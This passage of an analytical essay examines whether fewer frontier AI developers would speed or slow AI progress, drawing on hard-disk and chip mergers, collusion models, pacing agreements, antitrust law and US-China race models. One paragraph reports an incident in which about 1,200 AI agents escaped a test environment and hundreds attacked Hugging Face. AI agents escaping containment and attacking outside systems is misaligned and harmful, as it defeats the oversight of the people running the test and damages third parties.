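Seagate spent more on research, but nearly all of its increase in new models came from getting more models out of each unit of spending. Western Digital also spent more but produced fewer new models. Bennato and colleagues suspect this was because of conditions set by the Chinese competition authority. Western Digital had to run Hitachi's research, production and sales separately for years, and couldn't cut research spending below its earlier level. The two halves of Western Digital together employed 80,767 people, compared with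 53,602 at Seagate, although the two companies' storage shipments differed by only 8%.

Some of Western Digital's extra research may therefore have been duplication that a government required. Seagate's rise is better evidence, because China required it to spend at least $800 million a year on research, and it was already spending $900 million or more. But the study measures research spending as a share of revenue, which goes up when revenue falls, and disk sales had been falling since 2011, as Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2019) noted in an earlier version. The statistical method allows for revenue, but it may not remove the problem completely.

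The drop in patents is harder to interpret. Bennato and colleagues think the merged firms stopped filing duplicate patents and patents meant to obstruct each other. In the 2019 version of their paper, Seagate's patenting rose, so this result depends heavily on the method. Patents also may not measure innovation well. Igami and three co-authors found in 2026 that patent counts and citations did not predict new products and processes in the flat-screen industry.

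The study found no sign that going from five firms to three made the survivors less eager to do research. This is consistent with the plateau, and it counts against the hope that a similar fall in the number of AI developers would slow them down. But in all three deals the survivors acquired the departing businesses' assets, so the study can't separate the effect of having fewer rivals from the effect of having more engineers and technology.

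### Flat screens and advanced chips

Racing to build newer factories cost the makers of liquid crystal display (LCD) panels money. Igami, Kusaka and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare Gains from Product and Process Innovations*, studied seven large makers from 2001 to 2011. The newest generations of factories added $113 billion to the combined benefit of buyers and makers. Yet if future profits are discounted by more than 3.18% a year, the makers as a group would have been better off without those factories. Two of the seven earned reasonable returns. Each firm had to consider what would happen if it alone didn't build the new factories, and competition passed most of the gains on to buyers.

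Igami and colleagues then simulated mergers that reduced the seven makers step by step to one, in 4,803 combinations. Most of the mergers lowered the total that firms stood to gain from their investments. This is compatible with the plateau in hard disks, because the total can fall even if each remaining firm has as much to gain as before. The simulation keeps the investments that firms actually made and recalculates their value, so it doesn't show how much a smaller group of firms would have invested.

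The number of companies developing the leading generation of processor chips fell from four to three in August 2018, when GlobalFoundries stopped work on its 7-nanometre process, leaving TSMC, Samsung and Intel. GlobalFoundries kept using its factories to make older kinds of chips, so the three leaders did not gain its capacity. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre in late 2025. The gap between generations grew from about two years to about three, but shrinking chips also became physically harder, so the loss of a competitor may have played no part in the slowdown.

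Chipmaking continued to advance. A November 2026 paper by Igami, Ho and Jheng, covering 2015 to 2025, finds that each new generation cut the cost of a transistor by 23% to 34%. It also finds large and lasting cost differences between manufacturers, which helps explain why those that fall behind struggle to catch up. Intel, the leader until the mid-2010s, lost its position after long delays to its 10-nanometre process and has spent years trying to regain it. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government support, set a target of mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

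### Close rivals and distant laggards

Many economists expect competition to increase innovation up to a point and then reduce it, so that the relation looks like an upside-down U. The best-known version of this theory comes from a 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, and Bennato and colleagues describe it as perhaps the current consensus. In Aghion's model, the effect of competition depends on how close firms are to each other in technology.

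Suppose two firms have equally good technology. If competition is mild, each earns 8. A firm that pulls ahead earns 12 and the one left behind earns nothing, so pulling ahead is worth an extra 4. If competition is fierce, they undercut each other until each earns only 2. A firm that pulls ahead still earns 12, so pulling ahead is now worth an extra 10. Fierce competition therefore makes evenly matched firms innovate more, because innovating lets them escape it.

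Fiercer competition has the opposite effect on a laggard, because it reduces what the firm gains by catching up. A laggard earns nothing. If it catches up, it earns 8 under mild competition but only 2 under fierce competition.

The curve bends because competition also changes how many firms are closely matched. When competition is mild, laggards catch up quickly, so most industries consist of close rivals, and a bit more competition makes them innovate faster. When it is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the others have little reason to follow, so more competition mainly discourages laggards. This account fits the weak disk makers that invested less when they had more rivals. But strong and weak disk makers responded in opposite ways that roughly cancelled out, so Igami and Uetake found a plateau instead of an inverted U.

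Judging by their compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are probably close rivals in this sense. SpaceXAI, with about a third of OpenAI's compute, looks more like a laggard. Its lease of Colossus 1 to a competitor fits that description, but its plans to expand Colossus 2 don't. If a laggard dropped out, the leaders would still be close rivals and might have at least as much reason to hurry.

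Having fewer firms doesn't necessarily make competition milder. Aghion and his co-authors measured competition by profit margins rather than by the number of firms. Two developers with nearly identical models could compete harder than five developers whose customers rarely switch.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Making hard disks and developing frontier AI both require large investments that lose their value quickly. Disk-making equipment became obsolete within a few quarters, so a firm that stopped investing soon fell behind. Much of a disk maker's advantage was its engineers' knowledge, as is true of AI laboratories. These similarities make it plausible that AI developers, like disk makers, would keep up their research as the field shrank from five firms to three.

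Failed disk makers and failed AI developers leave behind very different assets. Igami and Uetake set the resale value of a closed disk maker's assets at zero, because its equipment had no use outside the industry and aged too fast to sell, so its capacity disappears. AI chips keep much more of their value, as Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 shows, and a rival can use them without buying the company. Closures in the disk model therefore probably understate how much the surviving AI developers would speed up after a rival failed.

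Disk makers in the 2010s expected their market to shrink, while AI developers expect theirs to grow enormously. AI developers are therefore more like the strong disk makers of the early years, whose research kept rising with the number of rivals, even beyond three. Losing competitors might then weaken an AI developer's motive for research somewhat more than the flat part of the curve suggests.

A lead also means something different in AI than it did in hard disks. Disks from different makers were almost interchangeable, and computer companies deliberately bought from several suppliers, so a firm in third place could still make money. If the first developer to build a much more capable AI could keep its lead permanently, the last two developers might race as hard as five would. In that case, the sharp drop in research that Igami and Uetake find with fewer than three firms might not appear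 until only one was left.

Their measure of welfare is also unsuitable for AI, because it leaves out catastrophes that hurt everyone. More innovation counts as a benefit in their simulations, so a duopoly is a bad outcome partly because it slows research. For a technology that could cause a catastrophe, the same slowdown might be worth the higher prices.

Governments acted only as competition regulators in the disk mergers, whereas in AI they may also finance or run a developer for national security reasons. But even as regulators, they strongly influenced who got the departing firms' assets. Europe and the United States directed some of Hitachi's factories to the weakest survivor, and China kept two research teams from merging for years. Governments could use similar conditions to decide which developer gets a failed rival's data centres, and how soon.

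## Whether a few actors can agree to go slower

Competition authorities watch markets with three or four firms partly because a group that small can easily agree to stop competing. Frontier AI developers might likewise find it easier to agree on a slower pace if there were only a few of them. The economics of price-fixing explains when such an agreement would hold, although a rival's secret progress in AI is harder to punish than a secret discount.

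### The textbook threshold

Suppose *N* equal firms sell the same product and together earn *M* per period by keeping the price high. A firm that secretly cuts its price a little takes every customer, and therefore all of *M*, for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Let *δ* be the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, so a firm with a *δ* of 0.9 treats $100 next period as worth $90 now. The agreement holds if keeping to it pays at least as much as cheating:

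$$\text{Value of keeping to it} = \frac{M}{N}(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots) = \frac{M}{N(1-\delta)}$$

$$\text{Value of cheating} = M$$

$$\frac{M}{N(1-\delta)} \ge M \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{N}$$

The threshold rises from 0.50 for two firms to 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five, because each firm's share of the profit shrinks as more firms join, while a cheater can still take the whole market.

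Impatience alone would be unlikely to stop five developers from meeting this condition. Gan uses a discount rate of 0.25% a month for AI developers. At that rate, if rivals notice cheating within a month, *δ* is 0.9975, which is high enough for 400 firms to meet the condition.

Unequal firms find it harder to agree. A firm with a share *s* of the joint profit needs a *δ* of at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest firm has the most to gain from cheating. If profits followed Epoch AI's compute estimates for the end of 2025, SpaceXAI would need a *δ* of 0.90. If SpaceXAI left and its compute disappeared, Meta's laboratory would become the smallest developer and need 0.82, or 0.84 if OpenAI took over the compute. In practice, a small developer doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone's customers, so it would gain less from cheating and need a lower *δ* than calculated here.

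### When retaliation comes too late

In the textbook model of price collusion, the threat of punishment works because a firm that cuts its price gains only one period's sales. A developer that secretly breaks an agreement to slow down gains a better model and keeps it after its rivals find out. If the model also speeds up the developer's own research, its lead could keep growing.

A small change to the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a cheater has a probability *q* of gaining a decisive lead, after which it keeps all future profits. Otherwise, its rivals retaliate as before. The agreement then holds only if

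$$\frac{1}{N} \ge (1-\delta) + q\delta$$

For very patient firms, this limits *q* to at most 1/*N*, which is 50% for two firms, 33% for three and 20% for five. An agreement among fewer firms can therefore survive a greater risk of a decisive lead. But once *q* is above that limit, more patience can't make an agreement hold, because a more patient firm also values the possible monopoly more.

This calculation leaves out the risk of catastrophe. A developer that fears a catastrophe has a reason to stay slow even if nobody would punish it for speeding up.

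### Two developers and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below this level. Above it, both firms face a hazard *λ* of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard may increase as the more capable firm gets further above the safe level.

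Each firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as it develops and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* as its rival develops. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk.

With a constant hazard above the threshold, the results depend on two cutoffs:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth from racing is worth more than the danger costs, even when both firms race. They can't sustain permanent pacing.
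- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a firm that is slightly ahead would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that always races. Racing in every situation is then no longer an equilibrium, while pacing is.
- Between the cutoffs, either outcome can last. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing.

For a hazard that grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make endless racing equally profitable.

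In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is one half and the equivalent hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Two level firms that race forever each earn 0.345 for every unit of their initial profit rate, and the formula gives 0.400 each if both pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down alone until its rival catches up and then races again, it earns only 0.340. Fear of being the only one to slow down could therefore keep both firms racing, and each would earn about 14% less than if both paced.

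The threat of retaliation can solve this problem. Suppose both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when each firm earns at least as much from pacing forever as from racing. The discount rate matters less here than in price-fixing. If the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate, because a rival sees any cheating at once and responds before the cheater gains a lead.

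The firms' choice also depends on how far capabilities already exceed the safety threshold. If the gap is large, waiting for safety research to catch up means a long period of lost growth, with the danger continuing throughout, so the firms prefer to race. If safety research is falling behind, an agreement becomes harder to reach the longer developers delay it.

A leader also has to give up its lead in this model. Under the pacing strategy, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits for it. Real executives would probably resist that, and their shareholders would probably resist it even more.

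Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to slow down.

### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay by adding a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During this lag, the capability creates no profit or risk, and rivals can't observe it.

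A cheater can now race for the whole lag before its rival notices, which gives it a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − *g*. The rival can race in response, but both have the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive because it makes the permanent lead larger.

The next table applies their formulas to the same example with a constant hazard. The last column gives the ratio of the cheater's profit to its rival's when retaliation takes effect, assuming the longest lag that still allows pacing. The hazard has no natural units here, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

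| Hazard above the safety threshold | Outcome when capabilities are visible | Largest profit advantage pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 1.1 times |
| 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 2.5 times |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, even a small secret lead makes cheating worthwhile. Above 1, firms can keep to a slower pace however long the lag, because getting ahead is too dangerous to be worth it. With a lag, though, all the firms could still end up racing at any level of hazard, including above 1.

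Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the lag. A company might gain by committing to let them in, because doing so would also make restraint more attractive to its rival.

### What two firms can't tell us about five

The model can't show how a third or fourth developer would change any of this, and even the direction of the change isn't obvious. If every additional rival reduced a firm's profit at the same rate *β*, each firm's profit would rise at only *α* − (*N* − 1)*β* when all *N* developers raced. The more developers there were, the less each would gain from a joint race, so they might agree to pace at a lower hazard. But if new rivals mostly took customers from one another, *β* would shrink and this effect could disappear.

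A larger group would also have more members to monitor, and just one of them could push the frontier above the safety threshold. An agreement among four developers wouldn't remove the danger if the fifth stayed out.

Both firms in the model have the same top speed, so it doesn't cover a survivor that has taken over a departed developer's compute. That survivor could stay ahead even if the other retaliated, so the threat of retaliation that holds the agreement together would be much weaker. If the compute disappeared or the survivors shared it equally, they would remain evenly matched.

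### What the developers have promised

The first big public appeal came in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Their signatures don't commit their employers to any pace of development.

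The same month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive cited this incident, along with AI's growing role in building its own successors, when he called for a slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so they can check its training and safety practices.
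2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought parts of the second would need government support for legal reasons. He estimated that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but he wasn't calling for a halt to training.

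Other executives replied within hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to let in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but proposed no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a version of the idea, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't endorse it. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour, since customers won't buy a dangerous product.

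So at most two of the five largest developers took on a new obligation in these exchanges, which concerned access for evaluators, and none accepted a limit on speed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brought in more companies. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though it mentions that lawmakers may later want to make the steps law.

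### Does the Accord slow anyone down?

Gan argues that an agreement on safety spending alone wouldn't slow developers down, because each company could still put as much compute into capability research as it likes. In his model, developers race harder when safety work improves. If all three developers raised the share of compute they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to 4% if they also followed a common rule on capability research.

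Audits might instead make each unit of safety research more productive. A 25% gain would lower the probability of catastrophe to 63% if developers kept their old pace, but they would speed up and raise it to 66%. Gan doesn't estimate how well the Accord's audits will work. A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a considerable achievement for a voluntary agreement.

Gan also claims that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, because each developer would gain by breaking it. This is less convincing, because the developers in his model can't change their speed once they have chosen it, so they can't retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, equally self-interested firms can keep a pledge if they see cheating soon enough. By Gan's own numbers, a one-month head start raises one developer's chance of winning only from 33% to about 35%. Rivals that discovered the cheating within a month or two would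 still have time to make it unprofitable.

The best case for the Accord as a first step is that developers can't enforce a speed limit until they can check one another's progress, and outside evaluators give them a way to do that. Amodei calls these evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Regular meetings on standards could also give companies practice at working together before they attempt something harder.

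But the Accord may not provide the right information. Its auditors check safety controls, and the companies don't have to publish the results. To tell whether OpenAI is secretly racing, a rival needs to know how fast OpenAI's unreleased models are improving. The stronger promise of employee-like access also seems to have weakened in practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argued in November that companies are letting evaluators in but withholding full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

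Gan also describes an agreement that would need no speed limit. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by doing more research, and each would bear the full danger its research created. Developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, they would publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors could read the findings too. Companies would also have to give away what they spend billions of dollars to discover, which makes this agreement even less likely than a speed limit.

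### How competition law treats a joint slowdown

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a bare agreement among rivals to produce less, whatever its motive. But when a restriction helps a legitimate joint project work, they weigh its harms against its benefits. Courts could treat an agreement to pace AI either way. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a court could see it as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

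Specialists disagree about how such a case would end. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have hurt themselves by talking about slowing down, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He says they should have presented joint safety tests as the aim and delayed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues instead that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output, and that the law protects restrictions needed for a legitimate collaboration.

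AI companies that set safety standards together could get into legal trouble if the standards limited how safe any of them tried to be. Clubic recalls that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaning exhaust fumes and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

Existing antitrust protections cover only part of what an agreement to slow down would need. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release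 it. Broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by August 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

To catch anyone breaking an agreement to slow down, developers need to know one another's research plans, use of compute and release dates. Competition authorities worry most about rivals sharing this kind of information, since members of a price-fixing cartel also monitor one another to catch cheaters. An independent evaluator could reduce the conflict with competition law by confirming only whether each company had stayed within the agreed limit, without passing its plans to rivals.

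### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The AI industry's push for an antitrust exemption met a mostly hostile response. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, found it suspicious that companies wanted both new regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under an exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*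 reports similar doubts in Congress.

Some officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that the law already permits legitimate work on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, which they had been doing for several weeks.

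These reassurances don't resolve Amodei's main difficulty. Sharing test methods or warning a rival about a security flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing on how fast everyone may improve their models. In mid-October, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also review a specific plan and say whether it would challenge that plan. Neither would be as secure as an exemption from Congress, which had not passed one by then.

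Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini had already filed a proposed class action claiming that the developers illegally agreed to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they trace the coordination to a statement in July, apparently the employees' letter. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public statements supporting a slowdown are weak evidence of one. Even so, the threat of years in court could discourage companies from agreeing to slow down.

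A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid most of this, because companies would be obeying the government instead of a deal with their rivals. It would also bind developers that preferred to stay out. Amodei proposed such a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and testing, with audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace the frontier more generally. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other voluntary steps towards these principles. But an American law couldn't set the pace for developers in China, and Amodei still opposed a pause partly because he feared that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first.

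## What a single national project would do to a rival state

A government could stop its AI companies from racing one another by merging them into a single project, but it couldn't merge a rival state's companies, so much would depend on how the rival responded. Davidson and Hadshar examine this for the United States and China. They treat Western development as American and consider two ways to centralise it: merging all the projects, or shutting down all but the leading one. Shutting down the others wouldn't speed up the leader unless it also got their chips.

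### What pooled compute would buy

According to Davidson and Hadshar, the pressure on the United States to race depends mainly on the size of its lead. A country two years ahead, unlike one three months ahead, can spend a year on extra safety work and still finish first. Developing faster now could therefore reduce the pressure to race later, when the models are more dangerous. This reasoning works best if the winner gets most of the benefits and both governments act rationally and know how large the lead is.

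The merged project would start with about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, based on what the five largest American developers together had at the end of 2025. In Gan's model of company races, research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so the project would work about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI. By his formula, that would shorten the 18-month takeoff period to about 12 months. The reduction is less than half because research in the formula also speeds up over time, and a project that finishes early misses the fastest months. But if bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas slowed the project's research by 47%, it would be no faster than OpenAI. This is only a rough calculation from Gan's formula, and Davidson and Hadshar give no numbers.

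A slowdown that large is possible. One reader of their article commented that a merger was more likely to slow development than speed it up, because the best-run of several companies would probably be managed better than a single project. The reply on their behalf tentatively agreed, but said a large enough increase in compute could change that.

A faster project also lengthens its lead only if its discoveries stay secret. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a leader's progress often helps its rivals catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

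### How China could respond

China might merge its own developers, and perhaps do so faster and more efficiently than the United States. The American lead would then stay the same or shrink. But China has much less compute to pool. At the end of 2025, its companies together owned about a sixth as much AI compute as the five American developers were using.

Theft could make up for some of that. A spy who copies a model's parameters, or weights, gets the model without paying to train it. Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China would probably attack it earlier and with more effort. If the project grew larger than the separate companies combined, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect. Davidson and Hadshar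 can't say whether theft would become more or less likely overall.

China could also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A blockade would cut off the supply of new AI chips and stop the project from expanding, although its existing chips would keep running.

If the US government justified the merger as a way to beat China, domestic politics could also make it hard to slow down later, even if the US had a comfortable lead.

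Davidson and Hadshar say it is unclear how a single national project would affect racing between the US and China. They guess that racing "would probably intensify", because they expect China to speed up and try harder to steal the model weights.

### Power at home, and the case for a merger

Their main objection to a single project is the power it would have inside the United States. Competing companies have to sell their best models to stay in business, but a single project could keep them to itself. It would also work closely with the government, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Its leaders might, for example, secretly train the models to serve their own interests. In the worst case, a small group could use the models to seize power and keep it permanently.

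Davidson and Hadshar don't think the benefits would justify this risk. They expect that regulators could restrain several competing companies and that the government could help each one protect its weights.

Someone could accept most of this analysis and still favour one project. Davidson and Hadshar list ways their guess could be wrong, and several of these together make a reasonable case for a merger. The government may be able to protect one project from Chinese spies but not five. Regulation may fail to stop the companies from racing. China may also have too few chips to respond, in which case the merged project would gain a longer lead that it could use to work on safety.

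The choice also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Anyone who thinks the chance is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power if that would reduce racing.

A government could also design the project to have less power. It could limit the project to basic model training and safety tests, and require it to give private companies access to models almost as good as its best. The companies would then adapt and sell these models. But the government could later withdraw this access, and by then the companies might no longer be able to build frontier models themselves.

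### Two powers or many

Political scientists have argued since the Cold War about whether two great powers are less likely to fight than several. Kenneth Waltz argued for two in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), while Deutsch and Singer argued for more in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). Deutsch and Singer defined stability to mean that no country becomes dominant, most countries survive and no large war breaks out.

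One argument is that lasting hostility is less likely when there are more countries, because a country's opponent on one issue can be its ally on another. With two blocs, every dispute sets the same sides against each other. The number of possible relationships grows quickly, since two countries form one pair and five form ten (*N* countries form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs).

In their second argument, Deutsch and Singer suggest that a country has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it moves towards war. If a country divides its attention equally among its rivals, each gets 1/(*N* − 1) of it, where *N* is the number of countries. With two countries that is all of it, and with five it is a quarter. If the minimum were 20%, no country in a group of seven or more would reach it. Arms races also become less likely as the number of countries grows, because no country can direct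 all its weapons at one opponent.

The table applies both formulas to AI developers, with three Chinese developers assumed for illustration.

| Developers | Number | Pairs | Attention each gives to each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American, three Chinese | 8 | 28 | 14% |
| One American, three Chinese | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| One American, one Chinese | 2 | 1 | 100% |

On this reasoning, national mergers would make the contest more hostile. But it is a poor assumption here that each developer divides its attention equally among its rivals. In the first row, five of a Chinese developer's seven rivals are American, so the Americans get 71% of its attention. In the second row they get only 33%, although the merged project has all their compute. A Chinese developer would more likely keep giving the Americans about 71%, now directed at a single target. That still supports Deutsch and Singer's conclusion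 and fits the worry that a merged project would attract more serious attempts at theft.

Waltz drew the opposite lesson from divided attention, arguing that a country watching many rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them, and that misjudgements cause wars. Waltz (2000) later added that uncertainty about countries' relative strength grows with their number. He also thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to deter each other and restrain their own allies. In 1956, for instance, the United States made Britain and France give up their attempt to seize the Suez Canal.

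Wayman argues in *Bipolarity and War* (1984) that the two sides agree more than they seem to. He separates the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. When two powers dominate, each can ignore a reckless ally because it doesn't need that ally. Before the First World War, by contrast, Germany depended on Austria-Hungary and followed it into a war with Serbia that spread across Europe. But tight alliances leave few neutral countries to mediate and few friendships across the divide.

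Wayman studied wars involving the major powers between 1816 and 1965. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when two countries held most of the power, but more likely when countries had formed two tight blocs. The nineteenth-century data support only the first finding. These are correlations from a small number of major wars, so they can't show that the number of powers caused the difference.

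His distinction is still useful for AI. A merger of American developers could turn companies with foreign customers, investors and staff into part of a government bloc, even though the number of states in the contest would stay the same. American developers would still depend on foreign suppliers such as TSMC, so the merger wouldn't make the United States self-sufficient in the way Wayman's argument requires. A crisis over Taiwan could therefore draw the United States in, much as Austria-Hungary's quarrel drew in Germany.

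A system of three powers may be worse than one of two or many. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2024) examines three such systems, from the third century BC to the sixth century AD, and claims that when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. Three ancient cases are weak evidence about AI, but if one of three developers failed, the other two would face a similar problem, because each would want the failed developer's chips and would want to keep them from the other.

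The dispute is mainly about war between states, not the speed of research. Deutsch and Singer note that their argument leaves out radical changes in the number or power of weapons, which advanced AI could bring. They also didn't think that having many powers was a permanent solution. They cite the city-states of Italy, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They hoped only that having more powers would give the world time to find a safer arrangement.

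### A race that danger doesn't slow

Two recent models deal directly with states racing to build AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has two equally capable states, each deciding when to deploy AGI. It uses five quantities:

- *V* is the value of AGI.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research.
- *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each state.
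- *I* is the cost of deployment.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second.

The two states can expect to receive

$$\text{First} = (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$\text{Second} = S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

A state deploys once it would rather be first than second. The cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. The trigger for deployment is then

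$$V=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

Suppose the second state gets nothing, deployment costs 10, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would do 100 in damage to each state. Both states are ready to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but the first state doesn't break even until it is worth 37.5. The two states together don't break even until it is worth 62.5, because a catastrophe would hit both. If the damage to each state doubles to 200, both are still ready to deploy at 12.5, but the first state's break-even point rises to 62.5. A more damaging catastrophe therefore widens the range of AGI values at which states deploy even though they expect to lose.

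Distrust makes this worse. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 75% chance, its trigger falls from 12.5 to 6.25. The more the state fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to build AGI first, so a limited AI disaster might speed up the race instead of frightening both states into stopping.

In this model, a single American project could make the race worse. Davidson and Hadshar expect such a project to give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI than competing companies would. That would reduce *S*, the losing state's share, and lower the trigger.

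Sharing the value has the opposite effect. In the example, a treaty that guaranteed the second state 40% of it would raise the trigger to 62.5, the point at which the two states together break even. The model also includes a fine on unsafe deployment, but the fine would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe. No government could afford that much, and a court would struggle to make a great power pay it.

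Two rival states can also hold back for a while if inspections confirm that neither is close to AGI. But as one gets close, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

The result depends on the strong assumption that a state can't make the world safer by waiting. This follows from comparing being first with being second at the same moment and the same level of safety. The model leaves out the possibility that both states wait, which a moratorium would require.

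### When both states would rather pause

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does let both states hold back. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically valuable mental work. One state may be ahead of the other, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins does so safely.

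A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. In the harshest version, a state that loses to a safe rival gets nothing. Suppose a state would lose with probability *p* if both made the same choice. If there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give approximately these conditions, whatever the size of the lead:

- The state answers a pause with a pause if *C* is at least 5.2*p* − 1.
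- It pauses even against a racing rival if *C* is at least 19.7*p* − 1.

The table works out the results for three sizes of lead.

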